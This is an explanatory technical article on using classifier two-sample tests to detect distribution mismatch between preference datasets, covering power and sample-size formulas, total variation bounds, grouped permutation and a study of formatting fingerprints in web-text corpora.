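# Auditing preference datasets for hidden distribution mismatch with classifier two-sample tests

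## Preference data and the ways two datasets can differ

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. Developers use them late in a language model's training to teach qualities, such as helpfulness or tone, that nobody can write a scoring rule for. The judge may be another AI model, a recruited annotator or a user of a live product, and developers often pool records from several of these sources. Two datasets whose individual records look alike can still differ overall in the content of their prompts, how the responses were produced, or what the judges favoured. A classifier two-sample test checks for such differences by training a classifier to predict which dataset a record came from.

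### One record, and what training does with it

A preference record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. In an invented example, the prompt asks why a pot of basil is drooping. Response A is a single line of advice to push a finger into the soil and water the plant if the top feels dry. Response B lists seven possible causes under headings and recommends nothing. The label is A. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that the label is only relative, meaning that the chosen response has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

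A reward model turns many such records into a scoring function. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Training pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones, usually with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write it as follows, with y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and N for the number of records:

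$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+)-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A record adds about 0.13 to the sum if the chosen response leads by two points, and about 2.13 if it trails by two points. The formula doesn't include the reason for a preference, so if the chosen responses happen to be shorter, short responses can get higher scores whether or not the judges cared about brevity.

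Training then uses the reward model's scores to update the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to widen the probability gap between chosen and rejected responses, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

### Where the records come from

In synthetic preference data, an AI judge supplies the label. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the best-known early example, *UltraFeedback*, from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models picked at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers can turn such scores into records by pairing the top-scored answer with a random lower-scored one.

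Later pipelines automate more of the work. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) generated the prompts as well as the responses and labels. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the user's side of each conversation, starting from a randomly sampled persona, and then wrote two responses to the final turn. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote became the label. A helpfulness record cost about one US cent, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled one. This price difference helps explain why, as Lambert reports, many new teams leave out human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

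Some synthetic records are created without a judge comparing the two responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes pairs in which the chosen response always comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the 260,000 pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage were created this way, and another 125,000 were labeled by a GPT judge.

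Crowdsourced preference data come from recruited annotators who follow written guidelines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 records, with prompts taken from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then rated the pair on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and gave a short written reason. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped the record if even those were too far apart, so the dataset leaves out many of the cases on which people disagreed most.

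Deployment preference data come from users of a live system. The prompts come from ordinary use of the product, and the deployed model supplies the response, often only one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a message. Users left hearts on roughly 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them to end a chat warmly. For training, the team raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% and counted every response without one as a negative example.

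A preference record compares responses, so a heart on a single response is not yet one. Some products show two responses side by side and ask the user to choose, which gives true pairs. An auditor who wants to compare emoji reactions with annotators' comparisons must first convert them to one format, or the sources will be distinguishable by format alone.

The three sources are named for who supplied the label, which leaves the rest of the record mostly unspecified. Wang and colleagues' annotators judged responses to prompts that real users had typed. *Olmo 3* lists 30,248 WildChat prompts in its wholly synthetic preference mix. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta took prompts from Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger traffic, capped each AI character at 3% of the conversations, and had annotators rank the resulting response pairs. They used users' own reactions only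 in a supporting role, because these stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Pooling makes the origins of the data even harder to trace. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources.

### Three places for a difference

It is therefore more useful to ask how a record came about than what its source is called. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of a record as a product of three factors:

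$$P(\text{record}) = P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{responses} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{responses})$$

The vertical bar means "given". Someone picks a prompt, one or more models answer it, and a judge compares the answers. The last factor, the labelling rule, is the probability that a source prefers one response over the other, given the prompt and both texts. Two datasets can differ in any of the factors. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) similarly distinguished noise in the labels from a shift in the responses for AI-generated data.

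Prompts are the easiest part to compare. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues sorted the prompts of several open DPO datasets by task. Mathematics made up 29% of the prompts in ORPO and 17% in TuluDPO, both general-purpose datasets. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a cleaner contrast because the same model answered real users' prompts for one dataset and machine-written prompts for the other. The prompts were the intended difference, and models trained on the two datasets were not equally good.

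A response mismatch can arise even when the prompts match. Suppose two teams start from the same WildChat prompts. One team follows Wang and colleagues and pairs the answers of two models from a varied pool. The other follows the recipe in *Olmo 3* and always pairs a large model's answer with a tiny model's. Large models write longer answers, so the chosen response in the second dataset is often much longer. Before any filtering, the gap in Olmo 3's pairs of this type reached 564 tokens (word fragments) at the 80th percentile, and the gap in GPT-judged pairs reached 538. The Olmo team therefore limited the gap to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data.

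Differences in the labelling rule matter most directly because a reward model is supposed to learn that rule. Movva and colleagues found that annotators of HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, tended to prefer responses that deflect unethical requests, whereas the strongest preference among users of the public comparison site LMArena was against refusals. A developer who pools the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences for the same kind of prompt.

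It is not always clear which factor has changed. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from the vendor Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks near "better" on either side of the scale, while annotators from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its staff to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual prompts Translated handled may have been easier, so that the responses were closer in quality. The labelling rule differs under the first explanation, but only the prompts and responses differ under the second, and the distribution of labels is not enough to tell which is right. To compare two labelling rules, an auditor needs both sources' verdicts on the same pairs, or at least on pairs that either source could have produced.

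### Why a mismatch can stay hidden

Reading the data is of limited help because a mismatch is a difference in frequencies, and any single record may look ordinary. In an extreme hypothetical case, two datasets contain the same prompts and response pairs, with the order within each pair randomized. Judges choose the shorter response 80% of the time in the first dataset and 20% of the time in the second. The labels are half A and half B in both datasets, and no record looks strange, since each group of judges sometimes picks what the other usually picks.

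Accuracy on held-out records, meaning records set aside before training, would not reveal the mismatch either. A reward model that learns "shorter is better" from the first dataset scores 80% on that dataset's held-out records but 20% on the second dataset. Held-out records come from the same prompts, response models and judges as the training records, so they share any quirks the model has learned. High accuracy on them shows that the model has learned this dataset's pattern, but not that the pattern holds elsewhere.

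Gaps between real datasets are smaller but of the same kind. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer3's human labels. It identified the preferred response in 79.3% of HelpSteer3's held-out records, but in only 61.0% of records from Anthropic Helpful, another set of human judgements about helpfulness. Part of the drop arises because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. Even when trained directly on that dataset, the same model reaches only 72.6% on it.

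Checks on label quality can also miss differences between datasets. Banerjee and colleagues labelled helpfulness pairs with a judge that voted 32 times on each pair, and on average 91.9% of the votes agreed with the majority. They warn that this stability does not imply agreement with people, and their own comparison with human verdicts tested a different model, the one that evaluated the trained systems. Djuhera and colleagues checked labels against an independent reward model and found 70–80% agreement in four datasets, even though the datasets differ in their mix of tasks and in who labelled them. Similar scores on such a check therefore don't show that two datasets are interchangeable.

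### What a two-sample test decides

A two-sample test compares two datasets as wholes to check whether both could plausibly have come from the same distribution, meaning one process that produces prompts, responses and labels with fixed probabilities. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. The auditor measures how different the datasets are and rejects the null hypothesis if the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. In a classifier two-sample test, the measure is how well a trained classifier can tell which dataset each held-out record came from.

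The classifier's inputs matter as much as its quality. In the invented case above, a classifier given only prompts and responses can do no better than chance, but one that is also given the label can tell the datasets apart by checking whether the judge chose the shorter response.

A two-sample test can raise a false alarm by rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions are identical. Auditors fix the rate of false alarms in advance, often at 5%. At that rate, a team that screens 20 batches with no mismatch should expect one false alarm on average. The test can also miss a real difference. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses it one time in five. Power grows with the number of records and the size of the difference. A negative result may mean that the datasets match, or that the auditor had too few records or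 too weak a classifier.

Total variation distance measures the size of the difference between two distributions. It is the largest gap between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same record. In the invented case, the event with the largest gap is "the judge chose the shorter response", which has probability 0.8 in one dataset and 0.2 in the other, so the distance is 0.6. The distance does not depend on whether the event matters. If every synthetic record ended with a stray line break and no crowdsourced record did, the distance would be 1 even if the labelling rules were identical.

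Published work supplies the parts of such an audit, but no standard procedure appears to combine them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin found no existing efforts to measure and compare preference datasets, and proposed measuring their scale, label noise and information content. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the closest to an audit by name, concerns changes in an annotator's condition during the work, which could distort labels within a single dataset. Classifier two-sample tests have developed mostly outside preference learning. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), for instance, adapts them to tabular data and credits David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab with working out their main theoretical properties.

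## The 2016 classifier two-sample test and how many records it needs

The usual form of the classifier two-sample test comes from *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). Friedman's *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* (2003) had earlier proposed training a classifier on two pooled samples, then using an ordinary one-variable test to compare its scores on the two samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab replaced the scores with a count of correct predictions, which makes it easy to calculate how many records an audit needs but reduces the test's power somewhat.

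### The test in five steps

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 crowdsourced preference records and wants to know whether one distribution could have produced both.

1. Pool the records and tag each one with its source, 0 for synthetic and 1 for crowdsourced.
2. Shuffle the pool and divide it into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability that a record is crowdsourced.
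4. Run the classifier on the held-out part, read any probability above 1/2 as a guess of "crowdsourced", and compute the share of correct guesses.
5. Work out how often chance alone would give an accuracy at least that high, and reject the null hypothesis if the answer is below the chosen false-alarm rate.

The classifier can be anything from logistic regression on word counts to a fine-tuned language model, and the choice affects which differences the test can find. Friedman expected methods based on neighbouring points to do well when two distributions differ in most of their variables, and decision trees when they differ in only a few.

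The two datasets should also contribute equal numbers of records. With 900 synthetic and 100 crowdsourced records, a classifier that always guesses "synthetic" is 90% accurate without learning anything. If the numbers aren't equal, an auditor can discard records from the larger dataset, or compute accuracy separately for each dataset and average the two.

### What chance alone produces

If the null hypothesis is true, a record's content carries no information about its source. The source tag of each held-out record is then like a fair coin toss, so the classifier predicts it correctly with probability 1/2, whatever patterns it learned in training. The number of correct predictions among n held-out records therefore follows the Binomial(n, 1/2) distribution, which has mean n/2 and variance n/4. Dividing by n gives the accuracy, which has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n).

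With 616 held-out records, the standard deviation of the classifier's accuracy is about 2 percentage points. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the classifier gets at least 329 records right, an accuracy of 53.4%.

A permutation test reaches a similar threshold without the binomial formula. The auditor shuffles the source tags, recomputes the accuracy, repeats this many times and checks how the real accuracy ranks among the shuffled ones. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2020) describe two versions in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing*. The faster one keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out tags. The slower one shuffles all the tags and retrains the classifier every time. Both keep false alarms at or below the chosen rate, and Kim and colleagues expect retraining to give somewhat more power. The number of shuffles limits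 how small the p-value (the probability computed in step 5) can get, so 99 shuffles cannot give one below 0.01.

### How many records a given margin needs

The accuracy margin ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 0.5. If ε is above zero, held-out accuracy varies around 1/2 + ε with variance (1/2 + ε)(1/2 − ε)/n, which equals (1/4 − ε²)/n. The test rejects when accuracy exceeds 1/2 + Φ⁻¹(1−α)/(2√n). Here α is the false-alarm rate, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. The probability of landing above the threshold is the power:

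$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

This is Theorem 1 in Lopez-Paz and Oquab. In the numerator, ε√n is the signal, and the term subtracted from it is the price of keeping false alarms rare. An auditor planning a test needs the formula the other way round, solved for n:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2+\Phi^{-1}(\text{power})\sqrt{1/4-\varepsilon^2}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

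For a margin of 0.05 at 5% significance and 80% power, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.842 × 0.497, or about 1.241. Dividing by 0.05 gives 24.8, and squaring that gives about 616. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last column doubles the count, assuming half of all records go to training.

| True accuracy of the classifier | Margin ε | Held-out records needed | Total with an even split |
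|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | about 150 | about 300 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 616 | about 1,230 |
| 52% | 0.02 | about 3,900 | about 7,700 |
| 51% | 0.01 | about 15,500 | about 31,000 |

For a small margin ε, the number of records needed, n, is close to 1.55/ε², so halving the margin quadruples n. Nobody knows ε before training the classifier, but an auditor can estimate it on a pilot sample, or pick the smallest margin worth detecting and collect enough records for that.

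With large datasets, by contrast, the test can detect very small differences. If an auditor compared the 40,476 records of HelpSteer3-Preference with another dataset of the same size and held out half of the combined records, the test would have 80% power at an accuracy of only 50.6%, assuming independent records. Friedman had already warned that such tests nearly always reject given enough data, because two real distributions are seldom exactly equal. At this scale, an auditor learns little from a rejection without an estimate of the size of the difference and a tolerance to compare it with.

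### From accuracy to distance

Accuracy supplies such a figure through its link with total variation distance. Call the synthetic distribution P and the crowdsourced one Q, and let A be the set of all records that the classifier would assign to Q. The classifier is right about a synthetic record when the record falls outside A, and right about a crowdsourced record when it falls inside. With equal numbers from each source,

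$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(1-P(A)\big)+\tfrac12\,Q(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)$$

Different classifiers correspond to different sets A. The best classifier puts a record in A exactly when the record is more probable under Q than under P, which maximizes Q(A) − P(A). This maximum is the total variation distance, so the best possible accuracy is 1/2 plus half the distance. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) calls this result folklore, and *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a line-by-line proof.

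In the earlier invented example, judges chose the shorter response 80% of the time in the first dataset and 20% in the second, which gave a distance of 0.6. At that distance, no classifier can exceed 80% accuracy. A classifier reaches this limit by guessing the first dataset when the shorter response won and the second when it lost.

In a real audit the inference runs from accuracy to distance. A true accuracy of 55% means a distance of at least 0.10, and 51% means at least 0.02. Held-out accuracy is only an estimate, however, so the auditor should subtract an allowance for chance. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives a way to do this. Let a₀ and a₁ be the shares of held-out records from each source that the classifier gets right, and m and n the numbers of those records. At 95% confidence, the distance is at least

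$$a_0+a_1-1-1.645\sqrt{\frac{a_0(1-a_0)}{m}+\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n}}$$

When the observed accuracy is 55% on both sources, the lower bound is 0.034 with 308 held-out records from each source. It rises to 0.087 with 7,750 from each, close to the estimate of 0.10.

There is no matching upper bound, because a weak classifier can score 50% on two datasets that are far apart. For example, a classifier that uses only word counts can't detect differences in word order.

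### Dividing records between training and testing

Records used for training can't also be used for testing. More training data usually gives a more accurate classifier and so a larger ε, while more held-out data makes a given ε easier to distinguish from chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that this trade-off is more pronounced for flexible classifiers, which can find subtler patterns but need more examples to do so.

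Training on more records can make the classifier more accurate but the test less powerful, because fewer records are left for testing. Suppose there are 2,000 records, and the classifier's true accuracy is 54% when trained on 1,000 of them and 55% when trained on 1,800. By the power formula, the first split leaves 1,000 records for testing and detects the difference between the two samples 81% of the time. The second leaves only 200 and detects it 41% of the time.

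Kim and colleagues showed that, for normally distributed data with a small difference in means, a test using a linear classifier, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results, has the most power when half the data is used for training. Power depends on the training share κ through √(κ(1−κ)). In their simulations with 200 samples per source in 200 dimensions, power for one size of difference was 44% when a tenth of the data was used for training, 72% at one half and 30% at nine tenths. Any training share from 30% to 60% gave at least 69%. Their theory does not cover pretrained language models, which may need fewer examples than a classifier trained from scratch, so a smaller training share could be better for them.

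Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The auditor divides the records into, for example, five parts and uses each part once to test a classifier trained on the other four. The five classifiers share much of their training data, so their combined score no longer follows the simple binomial distribution, and the auditor should set the threshold by shuffling tags and retraining. The auditor can instead repeat the random split several times. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) combines several splits to recover lost power and applies a single threshold to the resulting p-values. Reporting only the best of ten splits would raise the false-alarm rate.

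A single split also doesn't show how much the result depends on the training run. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) separates the variance of held-out accuracy into two parts. One comes from the finite test set and is at most 1/(4n) for n held-out records. The other comes from the choice of training data, random starting weights and optimization. Adding held-out records shrinks only the first part. If accuracy varies by several points between training runs, the auditor should report the spread rather than the result of one run.

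### Records that belong together

The binomial calculation assumes that the held-out records are independent. Preference records often break this assumption because several share a prompt or an annotator. In UltraFeedback, for instance, each prompt has four answers, which can form up to six pairs.

The first danger is leakage from training to testing. Suppose two datasets draw their prompts from the same distribution, and each prompt has six records, all in one dataset. If the auditor splits the records one by one, most prompts will have records in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then memorize which dataset a prompt belongs to and recognize its other records in the test set. This pushes accuracy far above 50% even though the prompts come from the same distribution.

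Leakage can also lower accuracy. If both sources labelled the same prompts, a classifier that memorizes a prompt from a synthetic training record tends to mislabel the crowdsourced test record with the same prompt. Accuracy can then fall below 50% and mask a real difference. The remedy in both situations is to split the data by group, so that all records with the same prompt, from either source, are in the same set.

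Splitting by group does not make the held-out records independent of each other. Suppose 616 held-out records come from 77 prompts with eight records each, and the classifier is always right or wrong about all eight. The test then has 77 coin tosses instead of 616, and the standard deviation of accuracy is 5.7 percentage points instead of 2. An auditor who still rejects at 329 correct guesses will raise a false alarm about 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Records in real groups are rarely so strongly correlated, but even a moderate correlation pushes the false alarm rate above 5%. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, note the same problem within a single text, where words depend strongly on their neighbours and a test that treats each word's representation as an independent observation is therefore making a false assumption.

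The auditor can also keep the false-alarm rate at its stated level by permuting in groups. If each prompt occurs in only one dataset, all records for a prompt should receive the same shuffled source tag. If both sources labelled the prompt, the auditor can toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two sources' tags. Records that share an annotator need the same treatment, and sometimes shared prompts and annotators link so many records that they form one large group.

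The number of groups then limits what a test can show. With three annotators on each side, there are only 20 ways to assign the six people to two sides of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, however many labels they produced. In the extreme case, a single AI judge labels an entire synthetic dataset. An auditor can group its records by prompt and test whether this judge's records differ from the crowdsourced ones, but the result does not extend to AI judges in general.

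### Trials on known differences

Lopez-Paz and Oquab first checked for false alarms by drawing both samples from the same normal distribution, with sizes from 25 to 10,000, and repeating each setting 100 times. At a 5% significance level, the rejection rate stayed at about 5% or below, apart from random variation.

They then compared samples from a normal distribution with samples from Student's t-distribution, a similar bell curve with a sharper peak and heavier tails. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance so that only the shape differed. In one series, they fixed the t-distribution at three degrees of freedom, which gives it very heavy tails, and varied the sample size. In the other, they fixed the sample size at 2,000 and made the t-distribution gradually more like the normal. They ran 100 trials at each setting. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 20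 units.

The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test missed the difference most often, as expected, because it compares average ranks and both distributions have the same centre. The Kuiper test, designed for one-dimensional data, did best. The neural network did almost as well, as did a kernel test called ME. Kernel tests measure how similar records are to each other, or to chosen reference points, and check whether those similarities differ between samples. A specialized test can beat a classifier on simple data, but the Kuiper test does not extend to data with many variables.

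The 2016 paper's experiment on research articles is closer to an audit of text. It used the 5,903 articles published at the NIPS machine-learning conference between 1988 and 2015 to check whether tests could separate those on Bayesian inference, deep learning, learning theory and neuroscience. The significance level was 1%, and each figure is an average over 500 trials. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the best-known kernel test. Its quadratic version compares all pairs of records, and its linear version compares only some of them to save computation.

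| Categories compared | Test papers | Classifier | ME | Quadratic MMD | Linear MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian and deep learning | 216 | 1.00 | 0.954 | 0.906 | 0.262 |
| Bayesian and learning theory | 138 | 1.00 | 0.990 | 1.00 | 0.238 |
| Bayesian and neuroscience | 394 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.952 | 0.972 |
| Learning theory and deep learning | 149 | 1.00 | 0.956 | 0.876 | 0.500 |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 146 | 1.00 | 0.960 | 1.00 | 0.538 |
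| Bayesian and Bayesian (false alarms) | 215 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.008 |

The classifier found the difference in every trial and raised fewer false alarms than the other tests. But the task was easy. According to the power formula, near-certain detection with so few papers requires an accuracy well above 60%, which is plausible for fields with their own vocabularies. In a second experiment, on photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the classifier's power was 0.997, and quadratic MMD reached 1.00. These results show that the method works on strong differences in high-dimensional data, but the formula suggests that with 200 records it would usually miss a small shift in a labelling rule.

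### Counting guesses or keeping the probabilities

Accuracy discards information about how confident each prediction is. If a classifier gives one crowdsourced record a 0.51 probability of being crowdsourced and another a 0.99 probability, both count as correct. The logarithm of the odds, or logit, is 0.04 for the first and 4.6 for the second.

Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, built their test on this quantity. They average the classifier's logits over the held-out records from each source and take the difference:

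$$\hat T=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} f(x)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y} f(y)$$

Here X and Y are the two held-out sets and f is the logit in favour of the source of X. They set the threshold by shuffling the held-out source tags a few hundred times, which takes almost no computation because the classifier has already scored every record. In their experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits, the test did better than a test based on accuracy.

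One theoretical reason to expect this is that, when both distributions are known, the most powerful test uses the ratio of their probabilities for the observed data. The odds from an ideal classifier equal that ratio multiplied by a constant that depends on the two sample sizes. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, prove that a test built on estimated odds becomes the most powerful possible as the data grow, if the estimated probabilities converge everywhere to the true ones. They concede that this condition is strong and somewhat artificial. In a simulation with 100 samples per source and 100 variables, every accuracy test had less power than the probability test using the same type of classifier.

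How much power a test loses by using accuracy depends on the problem. Kim and colleagues calculated the loss exactly for two normal distributions that differ only in their means, comparing the accuracy of a linear classifier with Hotelling's test, the classical method for this task. In this setting, accuracy is rate-optimal, meaning that as the number of variables grows or the difference between the means shrinks, the number of samples it needs grows at the same rate as for the best possible test. However, its efficiency relative to Hotelling's test is 1/√π, about 0.564, so it needs about 1.77 times as many samples for the same power.

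That factor is the product of two losses in their formula. Splitting the data evenly between training and testing contributes √(1/2), about 0.71. Counting right and wrong guesses instead of using the classifier's scores contributes √(2/π), about 0.80. So even in this simple setting, the split causes more of the loss than the counting does. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) supports the view that classification itself does not cause the loss, since a statistic that keeps the estimated class probabilities matches Hotelling's test for small differences.

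Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, give a larger penalty factor of 6.3 or more, but they derived it from an early draft of Kim and colleagues' paper, and the later analysis replaces it with 1.77. Their simulations, with 40 samples and 23 variables, still show a weakness in small audits, where accuracy can take only a few values and a test often cannot use its full false-alarm allowance. With 40 independent held-out records, 25 or more correct guesses occur by chance 7.7% of the time, and 26 or more occur 4.0% of the time. An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% therefore has to require 26 and loses some power. The effect fades as the number of records grows.

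Accuracy can still be a reasonable choice for some audits. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) shows that for several broad families of distributions, some accuracy-based test needs close to the fewest records possible in the worst case. This result depends on a well-chosen classifier, which an auditor may not have. Kim and colleagues recommend a tailored statistic when data are scarce and the suspected difference is easy to specify, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the difference is hard to describe. For example, an auditor who suspects only that one source favours shorter answers should compare lengths directly. For an open-ended audit of preference text, it makes sense to base the decision on the logits and also report accuracy, because accuracy converts directly into a bound on the distance between the distributions.

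### Recent tests on text embeddings

A classifier can be trained on text directly, but many recent tests use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarize a passage. Lopez-Paz and Oquab made a similar change of representation in 2016. Their tests on raw pixels separated real from generated photographs almost perfectly, whatever the quality of the images, because the generator left faint checkerboard patterns. So they reran the tests on features from a network trained to recognize natural images.

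Embeddings can make large differences in text easy to detect. *ChEmbed* (2025), a paper on searching the chemical literature, applies a classifier test to passages from research papers and encyclopedias. Logistic regression on embeddings compressed to 64 numbers reached 93.6% accuracy on passages matched for length. A classifier given only word and character counts scored 47.1% on the same passages, so length cannot explain the separation. The procedure refits the compression within each training fold so that information from held-out passages does not leak into the classifier.

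Weaker differences take more data to detect. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) reports power of about 0.83 for three kernel tests on embeddings of oncology notes, with a sample size of 1,500 and a false-alarm rate just under 6%. *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (2025) compares a sample of newsgroup posts about baseball with one that also includes some posts about hockey. The test checks whether posts from the same sample lie unusually close together in a 200-dimensional embedding space, and its power generally rose as it considered more neighbours. These results are specific to the texts and differences tested, so they cannot replace a pilot run on an auditor's own data.

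Two datasets can also have matching embeddings even when their texts differ. The *Doubly Robust* paper notes that distinct texts may receive the same embedding, in which case no test on the embeddings can separate them. More generally, the total variation distance between two sets of embeddings cannot exceed the distance between the original texts, so a lower bound computed from the embeddings also holds for the texts.

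These studies compare texts rather than preference records, so an auditor must also choose how to represent each record. Averaging the embeddings of the two responses discards the information about which one won, so two datasets with opposite labelling rules can look identical. Supplying response A, response B and the label as separate inputs keeps that information, but logistic regression adds up the effects of its inputs and so cannot represent "the response named by the label is the shorter one". Placing the chosen response first and the rejected one second solves this, because a simple difference between the two halves of the input then shows what the judges favoured.

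## Web-text datasets that a classifier can tell apart by their formatting

A classifier that beats chance has found some difference between two datasets, but the difference may be as trivial as where the line breaks fall. Surface features such as length, markup and line breaks can reveal where a record came from without revealing what the judge preferred or why. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, measured how much such features contribute when a classifier separates large collections of web text. Developers use these collections for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, so the records contain no preferences. The collections make a good test case because they are built from the same raw material with similar methods.

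### Seven versions of the same web

All seven datasets in the study start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their makers extracted the text, dropped unsuitable pages with simple rules, removed duplicates and, in some cases, filtered further for quality. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model, with 160 million parameters, to predict which dataset a document came from. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each dataset and tested it on 8,192 unseen documents from each.

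C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb went through much the same filtering, yet the classifier identified which of the three a text came from 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached 87.4%, which implies a total variation distance of roughly 0.75 or more. Accuracy on other pairs ranged from 69.4% for C4 and DolmaCC to 99.2% for FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline is easier to distinguish partly because its text extractor often inserts blank lines between sentences.

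People found the task much harder. Two machine-learning researchers looked through several examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 50 unlabelled documents from each with an average accuracy of 63%. Guessing would get 63 or more out of 100 right less than 1% of the time, so the researchers had probably noticed some difference between the datasets. But they had seen only a few examples, while the classifier had trained on several hundred thousand documents.

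LLM2Vec, a method that adapts an 8-billion-parameter language model to classify text, reached 82% accuracy on the three-way task in a setting where the small model reached 73%. When Mansour and Heckel trained only the small model's final layer and froze the rest, accuracy fell to 33.2%, about the same as guessing. An auditor who ran only that version would have found no difference between the datasets.

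The small classifier also struggled to tell GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's answers to the same prompts. It scored 51.3% on 800 held-out answers, well within the range of chance, while LLM2Vec scored about 70%.

### What the ablations isolate

Mansour and Heckel ran ablations on C4 and FineWeb, removing one kind of information at a time and measuring accuracy again. In three of the ablations, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite both datasets, each time with instructions that let it depart further from the original. They then trained a new classifier on each version.

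| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Sentence-by-sentence rewrite that keeps length, content and format | 83.2% |
| Freer rewrite that keeps length and content | 79.5% |
| Rewrite that also avoids line breaks and lists where possible | 66.0% |
| Original wording without line breaks, list markers or extra spaces | 72.4% |
| Word frequencies only | 63.5% |

The sentence-by-sentence rewrite changed many words but lowered accuracy by only four points, so the classifier can't have depended heavily on exact wording. Stripping the formatting lowered accuracy by 15 points, to 72.4%. This is the cleanest comparison in the table, because a fixed rule deleted the formatting and added nothing, and it shows that layout helped the classifier. The remaining 22 points above chance could come from topic, vocabulary, document length or something else.

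Word frequencies leave out word order and layout, so the word-frequency result shows that the two datasets use words at different rates. These differences could reflect subject, style or both, and a better classifier might have told the datasets apart more accurately from word frequencies alone. Broad topic probably isn't the main explanation, because C4 and FineWeb had similar mixes when GPT-4o-mini sorted samples into 13 themes, though they could still differ within a theme.

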